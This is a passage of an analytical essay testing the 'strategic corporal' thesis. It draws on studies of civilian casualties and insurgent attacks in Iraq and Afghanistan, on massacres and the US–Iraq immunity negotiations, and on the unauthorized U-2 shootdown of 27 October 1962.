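change in attacks = β × change in deaths caused by the Coalition + γ × change in deaths caused by insurgents + controls

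In the model, attacks rose after the Coalition killed civilians (a positive β) and fell after insurgents killed civilians (a negative γ). The link disappeared when the researchers replaced past deaths with future ones, which makes it less likely that a common trend drove both attacks and deaths.

Condra and Shapiro also compared weeks in districts with similar recent histories of violence. In this comparison, each civilian killed by the Coalition predicted 0.16 more attacks per 100,000 people in the following week. A typical incident killed two civilians, so in an average district of about 277,000 people it predicted about 0.9 more attacks (0.16 × 2 × 2.77).

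This is the figure people usually quote, but the main model's estimate is about sixty times smaller. Its β is 0.0027, or 0.015 extra attacks per incident, which is one extra attack for every 67 incidents. The difference may partly arise because a straight-line model gives great weight to extreme weeks, and in one week the Coalition killed 655 civilians in a single district. If attacks did not rise in proportion after such a week, the average effect per death would look very small. The *Online Supporting Evidence for "Who Takes the Blame"* also reports that the effect of Coalition killings weakens and loses statistical significance when larger districts are given more weight, when the model uses the logarithm of deaths, or when it accounts for attacks in neighbouring districts. Overall, the data support the direction of the effect better than any particular estimate of its size.

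The researchers think the effect works through information. Insurgents in Iraqi cities lived among people who could report them, and after a shooting fewer people may have wanted to help the Americans. The kinds of attack fit this explanation. After the Coalition killed civilians, gun attacks and roadside bombs became more common, and both carry a high risk that a neighbour will notice the preparations. Mortar and rocket attacks, which insurgents can launch from far away, became slightly rarer.

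### Afghanistan over six weeks

Condra, Felter and colleagues had better data on civilian deaths and injuries in Afghanistan, because the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) kept its own records. These list 4,077 civilians killed or wounded from January 2009 to March 2010. Insurgents caused more than 86 percent of these casualties. The researchers grouped the casualties and about 25,000 violent incidents by district and two-week period. They then matched districts with similar recent histories of violence and similar ethnic make-up, and checked whether those where ISAF had harmed more civilians later suffered more attacks.

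In Afghanistan, insurgent attacks increased after international forces killed or injured civilians. The effect lasted for months and peaked 14 weeks after the incident. It was strongest in districts where most people were Pashtun, the ethnic group from which the Taliban drew most of its fighters. Casualties in neighbouring districts had little or no effect, and casualties caused by insurgents had no clear effect. The researchers concluded that the motive was revenge by people who had personally lost someone or seen the harm done, because anger at news from elsewhere would have spread across district borders.

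The most widely reported result of the study is a simple rule of thumb. In a talk in Washington in August 2010, covered by the broadcaster RFE/RL, Shapiro said that avoiding two incidents with civilian casualties meant one attack fewer in an average district over the next six weeks. The calculation goes as follows:

- An average incident killed or injured two civilians.
- In the six weeks after it, each casualty predicted 0.083 more attacks per two-week period. District size cancels out, because the study divides both casualties and attacks by population.
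- Two casualties therefore meant 0.166 more attacks per period, and about 0.5 over the three periods that make up six weeks.
- Two incidents meant about one more attack.

The text of the paper puts the effect twice as high, at one extra attack for a single incident, but the estimates in its appendix support Shapiro's version. The margin of error runs from about 0.6 to 1.3 attacks for two incidents. An average district of 83,000 people had roughly seven attacks in six weeks anyway, so two incidents raised the total by about a seventh. Another method in the same paper gives a smaller estimate of about one extra roadside bomb over two months for ten casualties, with no clear change in the total number of attacks.

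Shapiro used the result to answer soldiers who complained that strict rules kept them from fighting effectively. In Helmand, the southern province with some of the heaviest fighting, he estimated that avoiding ten incidents would prevent six attacks and one American casualty. This is a good argument that killing civilians harms the army that does it. It does not settle whether strict rules make soldiers safer overall, because the study did not measure how many soldiers were harmed because they held their fire.

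### Why one study found an effect in Iraq and the other did not

Condra, Felter and colleagues applied the method from their Afghanistan study to Iraq and found no significant effect of civilian casualties on later attacks. But two of them had already found such an effect in Iraqi data from nearly the same years.

The main difference is the period over which attacks are measured. The Afghan method counts attacks in two-week periods and averages them over six weeks. In Iraq the effect appeared within a week and faded quickly. Condra and Shapiro's November 2010 draft of *Who Takes the Blame?* says it lasted under four weeks, and the published article says two to five. Such a short rise can easily disappear in a six-week average. Consistent with this, the supporting tables show that the effect of Coalition killings across Iraq is no longer significant when the researchers average attacks over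 a month. A footnote in the 2010 paper says the weekly findings also appear in two-week data, but less precisely.

In the weekly study, attacks rose after Coalition killings in districts where more than about half the people lived in towns, but they seem to have fallen in less urban districts. A national average combines both kinds of district. The study's results also show a clear rise in districts with a mixed population of Sunnis, Shias and Kurds, although its abstract states the opposite and Shapiro repeats the error in a later summary, *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties*. In Sunni districts the estimates are larger but less certain. The effect there is significant with the matching method, but with the main model it is significant only when incidents in which both sides killed civilians are left out.

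The researchers also explain why the two wars might have differed. Afghanistan was mostly rural and had few foreign troops for its size, so the Taliban could hide easily and mainly needed more fighters. A man who joined to avenge his brother helped them, but recruiting him and putting him to use took time. Iraq's insurgents had enough fighters and worked in crowded cities full of American soldiers. They mainly needed their neighbours not to inform on them, and people can stop informing overnight. The explanation is sensible, but the researchers fitted it to results from only two countries, and a third war with good data would test it more fairly.

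### Fewer tips

If shootings help insurgents by making civilians less willing to inform on them, tips should fall after a shooting. Shaver and Shapiro (2016), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, tested this with declassified American figures on tips from Iraqis. Most tips came by telephone, many through a national hotline. Insurgents tried to block the lines with prank calls and threats, so the figures include only tips that officials judged useful. They cover 13 of Iraq's 18 provinces from June 2007 to June 2008. A typical province produced 24 useful tips in a typical week.

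Useful tips fell by about 0.8 in the following week for every civilian the Coalition killed, and rose by about 0.5 for every civilian insurgents killed. Killings by the Coalition thus seem to have affected tips more, though the difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, the reason may be that people angry with the Americans could simply stay silent, whereas people angry with the insurgents had to risk torture and death to inform on them.

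In the Foreign Affairs article *The Military Cost of Civilian War Casualties*, Shaver and Shapiro (2017) put the result more simply as two fewer tips for two deaths. Losing even one or two tips out of 24 can matter. A single tip led Coalition forces to a bomb factory in western Iraq, and others helped them find and kill Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq.

The tips are the most direct evidence that ordinary people changed their behaviour because of what soldiers did, but they have limits. The researchers could not get the original data, so they had to read the numbers off printed graphs. Provinces are large, so many of the people who stopped calling may have lived far from the shooting. The figures begin in mid-2007, when the violence was about to fall, and no comparable records have turned up for the worst years. The study also does not link the missing tips to particular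 attacks that the Coalition might otherwise have prevented.

### What the shootings add up to

Civilians killed or injured by ISAF explain only a small part of the violence in Afghanistan, even when the small harm done by each of many shootings is added up. ISAF caused at most 14 percent of the 4,077 casualties, which is fewer than 600 people or, at two per incident, fewer than 300 incidents. If each incident led to an average of half an extra attack over the next six weeks, the total was fewer than 150 extra attacks. That is roughly 1 percent or less of the 25,000 or so violent incidents that soldiers recorded in the same period as the casualties. If the effect had continued at the same rate for six months, the share would still be under 3 percent. It could be somewhat higher, though still small, because the effect grew for the first 14 weeks and ISAF's records may have missed some casualties.

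In Iraq, the Coalition killed civilians at a fairly steady rate throughout the war, while insurgent attacks rose for more than three years and then dropped sharply. The civilian deaths may have kept the violence somewhat higher than it would otherwise have been, but they cannot explain why it rose and fell so much.

These studies also group checkpoint shootings with all other harm caused by the Coalition or ISAF, including harm from shells, bombs and military vehicles. Escalation of force accounted for about 11 percent of the women and children whom ISAF killed or injured, compared with about 6 percent for air strikes and over 16 percent for road accidents. Nobody has separated shootings from traffic accidents well enough to say whether relatives are angrier about a shooting at close range or more willing to see it as a mistake.

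Attacks can fail, and an army can suffer more of them and still win, so a rise in attacks in a district is not in itself a strategic outcome. Condra and Shapiro say that they measured only short-term violence, not its effect on the end of the war. Nor did any of these studies measure how civilian deaths affected relations with the Afghan and Iraqi governments, whose leaders complained repeatedly about the deaths and had the power to limit what foreign troops could do. That effect could have been larger than the effect on attacks. It is easier to see after a notorious case, such as the killings by American security contractors in Nisour Square in Baghdad, than after an ordinary checkpoint shooting.

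Research on other wars disagrees about whether harming civilians helps insurgents. Condra and Shapiro cite a study of Vietnam in which American bombing that killed civilians did more harm by reducing cooperation than good by weakening the insurgents. They also cite Jason Lyall's finding that fewer insurgent attacks came from Chechen villages after Russian artillery shelled them more or less at random. Such violence can apparently frighten people into silence as well as anger them. Later surveys by Lyall and others in Afghanistan agree better with the work on Iraq. Afghans who said that ISAF had harmed them supported it less and the Taliban more, while harm by the Taliban reduced support for the Taliban much less. These surveys are valuable partly because they come from different researchers. Shapiro co-wrote all three studies that measured attacks or tips in Iraq and Afghanistan, and their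 results for Iraq all rely on the same count of civilian deaths.

The evidence supports a modest version of the claim that civilian deaths added up to a strategic effect. Soldiers who killed civilians probably made their own district more dangerous for a few weeks in Iraq and for some months in Afghanistan. Commanders had good reason to reduce shootings, to protect their own troops as well as civilians. But no study shows that these deaths decided either war, and the best available figures suggest that their direct effect on the number of attacks was too small to do so.

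## Massacres after which the strategy stayed the same

The strongest case against the strategic corporal rests largely on massacres, even though they would be expected to do more strategic harm than checkpoint shootings. Most checkpoint shootings were mistakes, which people can forgive, but nobody can excuse a massacre, and the worst ones make news around the world. Feltey examined four notorious crimes by American soldiers, at My Lai in Vietnam, Abu Ghraib and Mahmudiyah in Iraq, and Panjwai in Afghanistan. He concluded that low-level incidents alone do not alter the outcome of a conflict and that the strategic corporal is a myth. Two years later, however, Lovell and Baker presented the idea as more relevant than ever.

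Feltey is right about the three massacres, at least for the first year or so after each became known. But he claims more than his cases can prove, and he leaves out most of a long dispute over whether Iraqi courts could try Americans. In that dispute, Iraqi politicians cited unpunished killings as a reason to refuse the legal terms that would have allowed US troops to stay after 2011.

### My Lai

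On 16 March 1968 three American infantry companies set out to destroy a Viet Cong battalion in and around My Lai, a hamlet in South Vietnam. According to Feltey, Captain Ernest Medina told his company to burn the houses, kill the livestock and destroy the crops, and said there were no civilians in the hamlet. Nobody fired at the soldiers when they arrived. They killed nearly 500 unarmed men, women and children, and gang-raped some of the women.

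A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, saw the killing from the air and landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers. He had the villagers flown to safety, and his report of the killing helped end the massacre. Thompson, a 24-year-old warrant officer, resembles Krulak's Corporal Hernandez more than anyone else in these cases does. He saved lives but did not change the course of the war either.

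Officers from the company up to the division covered up the massacre. In March 1969 Ron Ridenhour, a former soldier who had talked to some of the participants, wrote to members of Congress asking for an investigation. The reporter Seymour Hersh published the story that November, twenty months after the killings.

American strategy changed a great deal in those twenty months, but not because of My Lai. At the end of March 1968, after the communists' Tet offensive had shaken confidence in the war, President Johnson limited the bombing of North Vietnam and gave up running for re-election. President Nixon announced the first troop withdrawals in June 1969. Public anger about My Lai cannot explain either decision, because the public had not yet heard of it. When Hersh's story appeared, polls had shown for over a year that most Americans thought the war was a mistake. The withdrawals continued,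 and the last American combat troops left in 1973.

The scandal probably strengthened some people's opposition to the war, but many Americans protested against the 1971 court-martial conviction of Lieutenant William Calley, who had led one of the platoons. Nixon had Calley moved from prison to house arrest.

### Mahmudiyah

The crime at Mahmudiyah, south of Baghdad, happened on 12 March 2006, the date given in Fox News' *Iraq PM*. VOA's *Iraqi PM Says Country Should Investigate Rape, Murder Charges* (2006) reported the first arrest and charge that July. Feltey dates the crime to March 2005, but he also writes that the battalion involved arrived in Iraq in October 2005.

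The soldiers were guarding a traffic checkpoint and had been drinking whisky. Four of them disguised themselves and walked to a house where they had noticed a fourteen-year-old girl, Abeer Qasim Hamza. Steven Green shot her parents and her younger sister while others raped her. The men then killed her and burned the bodies.

Commanders at first blamed insurgents. According to Democracy Now!'s *Iraq Calls for Troop Immunity Review*, commanders learned the truth only when other members of the perpetrators' platoon talked about the crime in counselling sessions, after insurgents had abducted and killed two of the platoon's soldiers. Feltey credits the discovery to Private Justin Watt, who told a sergeant he trusted.

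Nouri al-Maliki, who had been prime minister of Iraq for less than two months, said immunity from prosecution had encouraged soldiers to commit such crimes "in cold blood". Leaders from across Iraqi politics joined him in calling for a review of the immunity, as Finer and Partlow (2006) reported in the Washington Post. The human rights minister said Iraq planned to ask the UN Security Council to lift it, according to JURIST's *Iraq will ask UN Security Council to lift legal immunity* (2006). Maliki told parliament that people who are free from punishment misbehave, and named Mahmudiyah, Sadr City, Abu Ghraib and Haditha as places where Americans had done so.

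Iraq had no status of forces agreement (a treaty that sets out the legal position of foreign troops) with the United States in 2006, although Feltey writes that Maliki was threatening to re-evaluate one. Colvin (2006), in *Criminal case throws spotlight on US-Iraq ties*, explained for Reuters that the immunity Maliki objected to came from Order 17, a decree that the American governor, Paul Bremer, had signed the day before he handed power to an Iraqi government in June 2004. No elected Iraqi government had agreed to it.

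The threat had little effect at the time. A Baghdad academic told Colvin that Maliki would certainly ask the foreign troops to stay, and in November 2006 the Security Council renewed their mandate at Iraq's request. The soldiers kept their immunity, and President Bush sent more troops the following year. Up to that point, Feltey is right that the crime had no tangible effect on the war.

### Panjwai

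Early on 11 March 2012 Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left a small base in Panjwai, a district of southern Afghanistan, and began killing people in their homes. He returned to the base, then went out and killed more. In all he murdered sixteen people, nine of them children, and set fire to some of the bodies. Nobody had ordered or encouraged him. He surrendered when he came back after the second trip, so the world heard about the massacre within hours.

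The Afghan government responded more strongly than Iraq's had in 2006. Afghan lawmakers demanded that Bales stand trial in Afghanistan, talks on a partnership agreement with the United States stopped, and President Hamid Karzai told NATO forces to leave the villages. But Karzai and Obama signed the agreement on 1 May, and Feltey notes that NATO troops were still working from small outposts in villages in late 2013. The 2010 plan to hand responsibility for security to Afghan forces by the end of 2014 did not change.

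The United States did make one concession within a month, agreeing on 8 April to put Afghan forces formally in charge of night raids on homes. This changed the Americans' permission to operate, and Feltey does not weigh it. But Karzai had been demanding it for years, so the massacre can at most have strengthened his position at the end of a long negotiation.

### Feltey's argument

Feltey's reasoning comes down to three premises:

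- If low-level acts can change strategy, the worst and most publicised crimes should have changed it.
- None of his four cases did.
- Where there was strategic damage, the policies of senior leaders caused it.

The first premise is a sensible reason for choosing notorious cases, but it depends on more horrifying acts having larger effects. Feltey's chapter on Panjwai suggests otherwise. In February 2012, a few weeks before the massacre, American personnel at the Parwan detention centre burned copies of the Quran. Mass protests followed across the country, and Afghan security forces killed six American servicemen. Feltey describes the protests after Panjwai, where Bales killed sixteen people, as insignificant by comparison. The effect of an act also depends on what it means to those who hear of it, and on whether their government can refuse something the foreign army needs.

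Four cases are also too few to rule out an occasional effect. If one notorious crime in ten changed a strategic decision, the chance of finding no change in four would still be 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. Feltey would need 29 cases without an effect to bring that chance below 5 percent. The four massacres are enough to refute the claim that such acts always have strategic consequences, but not Krulak's more careful statement that an outcome "may hinge" on a small-unit leader.

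The second premise depends on what counts as a strategic effect. Feltey looks for "immediate, irrevocable strategic consequences", which is far more than Krulak claimed. Few decisions in war are irrevocable. Obama withdrew the last American troops from Iraq in 2011 and sent others back in 2014, so by this standard even a president's order to end a war would not qualify. Requiring an immediate effect is just as restrictive, because it rules out any grievance that matters only years later, when a government must decide whether foreign troops may stay.

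Feltey also contradicts himself about Abu Ghraib. In his chapter on it, he calls the abuse "the proximate cause of most likely irreversible damage" to American strategy in Iraq and the Middle East. Ten pages later, he writes of his four cases that "in every case, no significant strategic results were noted". If the first statement is true, one of his four cases is a counterexample to his thesis. The second fits the evidence about the war itself better, though in making it he overlooks the change in the law on interrogation.

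Feltey's best reply is the third premise. He argues that the damage from Abu Ghraib came from policies "written by strategic leaders", which the soldiers' crimes merely exposed. This argument also applies to part of My Lai. Medina's orders had already treated the hamlet as a target to destroy, and American commanders in Vietnam measured progress partly by counting enemy dead, which gave soldiers a reason not to ask who the dead were. It applies much less to Mahmudiyah and Panjwai, where the killers broke the rules they had been given.

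Some policy lies behind almost everything soldiers do, so a critic could always blame the policy alone. Comparing units under the same policy helps test that explanation. Many American platoons in Iraq had exhausted soldiers and weak leaders in 2006, but very few murdered a family. When most people under a policy do not commit a crime, the few who do are at least partly responsible for the crime's consequences.

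### Haditha and Nisour Square

Two killings that Feltey did not choose as case studies came to matter more in Iraqi politics than Mahmudiyah. On 19 November 2005 a roadside bomb killed a Marine in Haditha, a town in western Iraq. Within a few hours Marines killed 24 Iraqis, many of them in their homes. The dead included a blind 76-year-old man and, in one house, girls aged 14, 10, 5, 3 and 1, whose death certificates The Washington Post cited in May 2006.

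Senior officers saw no need to investigate. Schmidt's *Classified documents reveal US military mindset at time of Haditha massacre* draws on 400 pages of secret interviews that a New York Times reporter found in a junkyard near Baghdad. Major General Steve Johnson, the American commander in the province, told investigators that he had considered the deaths "a cost of doing business". The military opened its inquiries only after Time magazine brought it survivors' accounts and a video by an Iraqi journalism student. The authorities dropped the charges against six of the eight accused Marines, and a court martial acquitted another. The last pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty in 2012 and did not go to prison.

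The photographs that Marines took of the dead at Haditha stayed hidden for many years, which Common Dreams gives as one reason the massacre is less well known than Abu Ghraib. But people in Iraq knew about the massacre without the photographs.

Security contractors, not soldiers, carried out the other killing. On 16 September 2007 guards from Blackwater, an American company working for the State Department, drove a convoy the wrong way into Nisour Square in Baghdad. They opened fire on a car and kept shooting after it had stopped. Mockaitis's *Soldiers of Misfortune?*, a study for the US Army War College, reports that they killed 14 civilians and wounded 20; Iraqi officials counted 17 dead. The guards said they had come under attack, but the FBI found no evidence of this and concluded that some of them had mistaken their colleagues' shots for Iraqi fire.

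Blackwater already had a bad reputation in Baghdad. On Christmas Eve 2006 a drunk employee shot dead a guard of the Iraqi vice president, and the company quickly got the employee out of the country. After Nisour Square, Maliki tried to stop Blackwater from working in Iraq, but Order 17 protected contractors as well as soldiers. An American judge dismissed the case against the guards at the end of 2009, and an appeals court revived it in April 2011. No jury convicted any of them until 2014, so when Iraq had to decide on immunity in 2011, nobody had gone to prison for the killings at either Haditha or Nisour Square.

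### The agreement of 2008

Maliki, who could only complain about immunity in 2006, could bargain over it by 2008 because the UN mandate would expire at the end of the year and American troops would then need Iraq's permission to stay. A commentary in JURIST (2008) argued that weak prosecutions over Haditha and Abu Ghraib had made Iraqis more hostile to immunity, and that this hostility was one cause of the deadlock in the talks.

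The Iraqi parliament ratified an agreement in November 2008 that took effect on 1 January 2009, according to EBSCO (2021). It required all American troops to leave by 31 December 2011. Soldiers kept nearly all of their immunity. Iraqi courts could try them only for serious, premeditated crimes committed off duty and off base, and the Americans would decide who had been on duty. Contractors lost their immunity altogether.

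Nisour Square is the most likely reason for this difference. Soldiers had killed more Iraqis than contractors had, but the United States would not have stayed without legal protection for its troops. It could give up protection for contractors, whom the shooting had made hard to defend even in Washington. According to CounterPunch (2013), Iraqi soldiers and police also wanted foreign security companies out so that they could take over the contracts. Without the shooting, Iraq would probably still have asked for jurisdiction over contractors, but the Americans would have had less reason to agree.

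The consequences were even clearer for Blackwater. In January 2009 Iraq refused to license the company because of what a few of its guards had done with machine guns and rifles, and the State Department let Blackwater's main contract in the country lapse that spring. Losing permission to operate counts as a strategic outcome for a company, although other security firms stayed in Iraq.

The withdrawal date is much harder to trace to any killing. Common Dreams' *Final Text of Iraq Pact Reveals a US Debacle* (2008) attributed the agreement to Maliki's own political aims, which American officials had missed because they thought of him as a client. The draft also barred American troops from detaining anyone without an Iraqi decision, so Maliki was trying to recover control over far more than criminal trials. Given that aim, he would probably have demanded a withdrawal date even if Haditha and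 Nisour Square had never happened.

### The refusal of 2011

By 2010 many American and Iraqi officials wanted some US troops to stay beyond 2011 to train Iraqi forces and fight terrorism. James Jeffrey, the American ambassador in Baghdad during the negotiations, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that Obama eventually settled on a force of 5,000 and was willing to keep the legal terms of 2008, but only if the Iraqi parliament ratified them (*Behind the U.S. Withdrawal from Iraq*, 2014). The Senate Armed Services Committee heard in 2011 that American commanders also opposed leaving troops in Iraq without immunity.

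In early October 2011 the main Iraqi parties agreed to invite American trainers but not to give them immunity. In *With immunity ruled out, U.S. troops unlikely to stay in Iraq*, Gutman (2011) asked two politicians from Iraqiya, a bloc in the governing coalition, why. Iskander Witwit, a senior member of parliament's defence committee, said that so many people had been killed and "there was no proper closure". The bloc's spokesman, Omar al-Mashhadani, mentioned the torture at Abu Ghraib and the failure to punish any Marine for Haditha. In December the Associated Press (2011) reported that Iraq was also refusing immunity to a NATO training mission, and that Nisour Square was prominent among the incidents behind the refusal.

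On 21 October Obama announced that all the troops would come home by the end of the year. The next day Maliki said that the issue of immunity had ended any chance of extending the mission (Arrott, 2011, *Maliki*, VOA).

This sequence is the strongest counterexample to Feltey's argument. A handful of Marines and guards committed the killings, Iraqi politicians gave them as a reason for their refusal, and the refusal affected how many American troops were in Iraq in 2012. Schmidt called the lack of convictions for Haditha one of the main reasons American combat troops left. HuffPost's *It Was the 2007 Nisour Square Blackwater Killings, Not Wikileaks* went further and blamed the refusal mainly on the Nisour Square killings. However, it is an opinion piece, and the politicians Gutman interviewed named other places.

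Mahmudiyah does not come up in Gutman's interviews, although it had caused the first big dispute over immunity. One possible reason for the omission is that American courts gave the main culprits very long sentences. But two interviews are little evidence, and al-Mashhadani did mention Abu Ghraib, for which courts martial had convicted eleven soldiers. He complained that no top officer or member of the Bush administration had been punished for it.

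### Other reasons for the refusal

A politician looks better refusing immunity because of past massacres than refusing it to keep his coalition together. Jeffrey, who took part in the negotiations, names no massacre among the causes of their failure. He points to votes in parliament and to public opinion, citing polls in which fewer than 20 percent of Iraqis wanted American troops in their country.

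Only the Kurdish parties, which held about 60 of parliament's 325 seats, were ready to support immunity. Maliki's side had about 120 seats and could have passed the agreement with the Kurds, but he would not commit himself. He needed the followers of the cleric Moqtada al-Sadr for his majority. They held another 40 seats, opposed any American presence, and were threatening to revive their militia if the troops stayed, according to Informed Comment (2011). Resentment of immunity in the region also predated Haditha by decades. In the 1960s, Ayatollah Khomeini campaigned against the legal privileges of American troops in Iran.

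Both leaders also had something to gain if the talks failed. The Associated Press (2011) pointed out in October that Obama could say he had kept his promise to end the war, and Maliki could say he had restored Iraq's sovereignty. McEvers (2011) reported for NPR that Maliki took the credit on state television and reminded viewers that people had expected the Americans to occupy Iraq forever.

Iraq's parliament accepted immunity for soldiers in 2008, after Abu Ghraib, Haditha, Mahmudiyah and Nisour Square, but refused to do so in 2011. In 2014, after the Islamic State had overrun much of northern Iraq, the government again promised legal protection to American troops. All three decisions came after the killings, and they differed most in how badly Iraq needed American help. In 2011 the country seemed stable and was earning well from oil.

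Afghanistan is a similar case. In September 2014, two and a half years after the Panjwai massacre, its new government signed an agreement that gave the United States the sole right to try its own soldiers. Afghans had good reason to remember the killings by Bales, but their government could not pay its army without foreign money.

The American terms were also less fixed than they had seemed. In 2011 Maliki suggested that he could sign an agreement without a vote in parliament, and Washington refused. emptywheel's *Immunity Empire* (2014) notes that Obama accepted that kind of assurance in 2014. The Daily Beast's *Obama Does a U-Turn on Immunity for U.S. Troops in Iraq* reports that the special operations troops he sent had only the promise of a government that was about to change. Jeffrey calls this an emergency exception to the usual policy, but it means the White House could have taken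 the risk in 2011 if it had wanted badly enough to keep the troops there.

The killings probably contributed to the refusal. They made a vote for immunity embarrassing for politicians who were otherwise willing to have American trainers, and the failed prosecutions gave those politicians a good argument against trusting American courts. Without the killings, a deal would have been somewhat more likely, but the Sadrists and a hostile public would still have opposed it, and the two leaders were willing to go without it. Only about 5,000 trainers were at stake, because the 2008 agreement had already set the date for everyone else to leave. Jeffrey believes the trainers would have improved American intelligence and the Iraqi army, but he dismisses the idea that they could have healed the sectarian divisions that the Islamic State exploited.

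Much of this supports Feltey's best reply. The people who wrote Order 17, hired Blackwater and failed to secure convictions all ranked far above the men who fired, and Witwit's complaint was about them as much as about the killers. No single massacre decided the matter, as Feltey would expect. But he also writes that as such incidents accumulated, they put pressure on senior leaders without affecting strategy or policy. The dispute over immunity is good evidence against that claim, because the contractors lost their legal protection in 2008 and the soldiers could not get theirs renewed in 2011.

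## Three low-level acts on 27 October 1962

Resentment over the killings in Iraq took years to affect negotiations. In a confrontation between two nuclear powers, leaders can face the consequences of a subordinate's act within hours, and they may have to respond before they know who ordered it. This happened twice on Saturday 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, and may nearly have happened a third time.

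The crisis had begun on 14 October, when an American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, remove the missiles. By the 27th the two leaders were negotiating terms by letter. That day Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without approval from Moscow, another U-2 strayed over the Soviet Union, and the captain of a Soviet submarine may have come close to firing a nuclear torpedo. The men involved all outranked corporals, and two were generals, but they were far below Kennedy and Khrushchev, who alone had the right to decide on war.

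### The shot over Cuba

Major Rudolf Anderson's U-2 crossed into Cuban airspace soon after nine in the morning. The historian Serhii Plokhy, writing in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reconstructs the Soviet response from officers' recollections. General Issa Pliyev, who commanded the Soviet troops in Cuba, had told his officers an hour earlier to fire only if the Americans attacked. Regimental commanders nevertheless kept asking for permission to shoot, and a duty officer passed the request to headquarters near Havana. Pliyev, who was ill, had gone to rest after a sleepless night and could not be reached.

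That left two of his deputies, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz. Both knew that nobody was to fire at American planes without Pliyev's direct order. They also knew that this plane had been photographing Soviet positions for more than an hour, and the radar operator said they had about five minutes before it turned back towards Guantanamo. Grechko said he had decided to shoot it down and supposed they would both answer for it. Garbuz agreed. Lieutenant Aleksei Riapenko pressed the button on his major's order, and Anderson died.

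The generals had a sensible tactical reason for the shot, since the photographs would be in Washington within hours. But even tactically it gained little. The evening before, Pliyev and Garbuz had concluded that the Americans had already found many of the missile sites. The two deputies also did not know how the diplomacy was going. Malinovsky (1962), in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, which uses code names for himself and Pliyev, complained that they had been "too hasty" when a peaceful agreement was emerging. Krulak's Corporal Hernandez chose well partly because he knew who else was on the way, whereas Grechko, despite his higher rank, had less information for the decision he faced.

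As far as the published documents show, Moscow punished nobody. *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev* (Ivanov and Malinovsky, 1962) gave the purpose of the shot and the number of the regiment, but did not name anyone who had ordered it. Malinovsky did tighten control. According to a second telegram from him, on 28 October he forbade Pliyev to send up fighters, having already ordered that the type of missile that had hit Anderson not be used.

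### What Washington had planned

On 23 October Kennedy had approved a plan for the loss of a U-2, recorded in the JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962). If the loss was clearly due to hostile action, his advisers were expected to recommend "immediate retaliation" against the surface-to-air missile (SAM) site most likely responsible. If Kennedy was unavailable and the evidence was very clear, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, could give the order. Eight attack aircraft stood ready and could destroy SAM sites within two hours, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council*.

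News of the shot reached Kennedy hours later, during the committee meeting that began at four in the afternoon. He secretly taped the discussion, and Bundy and Blight (1987) published an edited transcript as *October 27, 1962*. McGeorge Bundy had attended as Kennedy's national security adviser. Kennedy described the shot as an escalation and asked how it fitted with Khrushchev's conciliatory message of the night before and with what he took to be a change in Soviet orders. McNamara said he did not know how to interpret it.

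Others were surer that the shot was deliberate. Alexis Johnson of the State Department said that undisciplined Cuban gunners might open fire on their own, but that a Russian crew firing from a SAM site was "not any accident". John McCone, the director of the CIA, spoke of a new order that went against Khrushchev's public statements. Llewellyn Thompson, the adviser who knew the Soviet leaders best, linked the shot to a change in Khrushchev's terms. On Friday Khrushchev had offered to settle for a promise not to invade Cuba, but on Saturday he demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. Thompson thought the Soviets had "upped the price" and "upped the action".

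The inference was reasonable but wrong. Khrushchev had increased his demands, but two deputies in a bunker had ordered the military escalation. Because the Soviet army had a reputation for discipline, the Americans mistook an act of disobedience for a government decision.

### Why Kennedy waited

For part of the afternoon, the committee talked as if a reprisal were settled. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to attack the SAM site the next day, and McNamara agreed. Officials began to discuss how to word the announcement, but Kennedy ended the meeting without ordering the strike.

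The usual explanation is that Kennedy doubted whether Khrushchev had ordered the shot. The best evidence is a recollection by Ted Sorensen, his speechwriter and adviser, at the fortieth anniversary of the crisis. In the JFK Library's podcast *Black Saturday* (2022), Sorensen remembers Kennedy telling the chiefs not to move so fast and to find out "who authorized that shot". Kennedy may well have said this, but by the anniversary Sorensen knew that Moscow had not authorized it. Kennedy's remark on tape about a change of orders suggests that he was puzzled and not yet thinking of disobedience.

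The tape better supports other reasons. When Bundy asked whether aircraft could hit the site that night, McNamara said it was too late, so everyone had until morning. Kennedy also pointed out that destroying one site would leave the next pilot exposed to all the others. McNamara said a larger attack on Cuba would almost certainly end in an invasion, the Soviet Union would probably respond by attacking the American missiles in Turkey, and NATO would then have to hit Soviet ships or bases in the Black Sea. Meanwhile, a letter to Khrushchev was about to go out, and a reprisal could have wrecked the offer before he read it.

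At nine that evening Kennedy said that if the Soviets or Cubans fired on American planes again the next day, the air force should take out the SAM sites, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962). He also approved the call-up of 24 air reserve squadrons needed for an invasion. Historians disagree about what he would have done next. Blight thinks that Kennedy went to bed knowing he would trade away the Turkish missiles rather than go to war. Max Hastings, in the same podcast as Sorensen, says that nobody could have been sure that Kennedy wouldn't order bombing on the Monday or Tuesday. The record of the evening meeting fits Hastings's view somewhat better, since strikes on SAM sites would have killed Russians and given Khrushchev a similar choice about reprisals.

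### What the shot changed

The shot had its clearest effect in Moscow. Plokhy quotes Khrushchev's aide Oleg Troyanovsky, who recalled that the news "seriously alarmed" Khrushchev because a middle-ranking commander had given the order. On 28 October Khrushchev asked the Presidium, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, to approve removing the missiles, and nobody objected.

The unauthorized shot that killed the pilot had also given Washington a stronger argument for a quick settlement. The president's brother Robert made that argument to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, on Saturday evening. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962) reports that Robert Kennedy said the military wanted to return fire and the government would have to do so. He also promised privately that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey.

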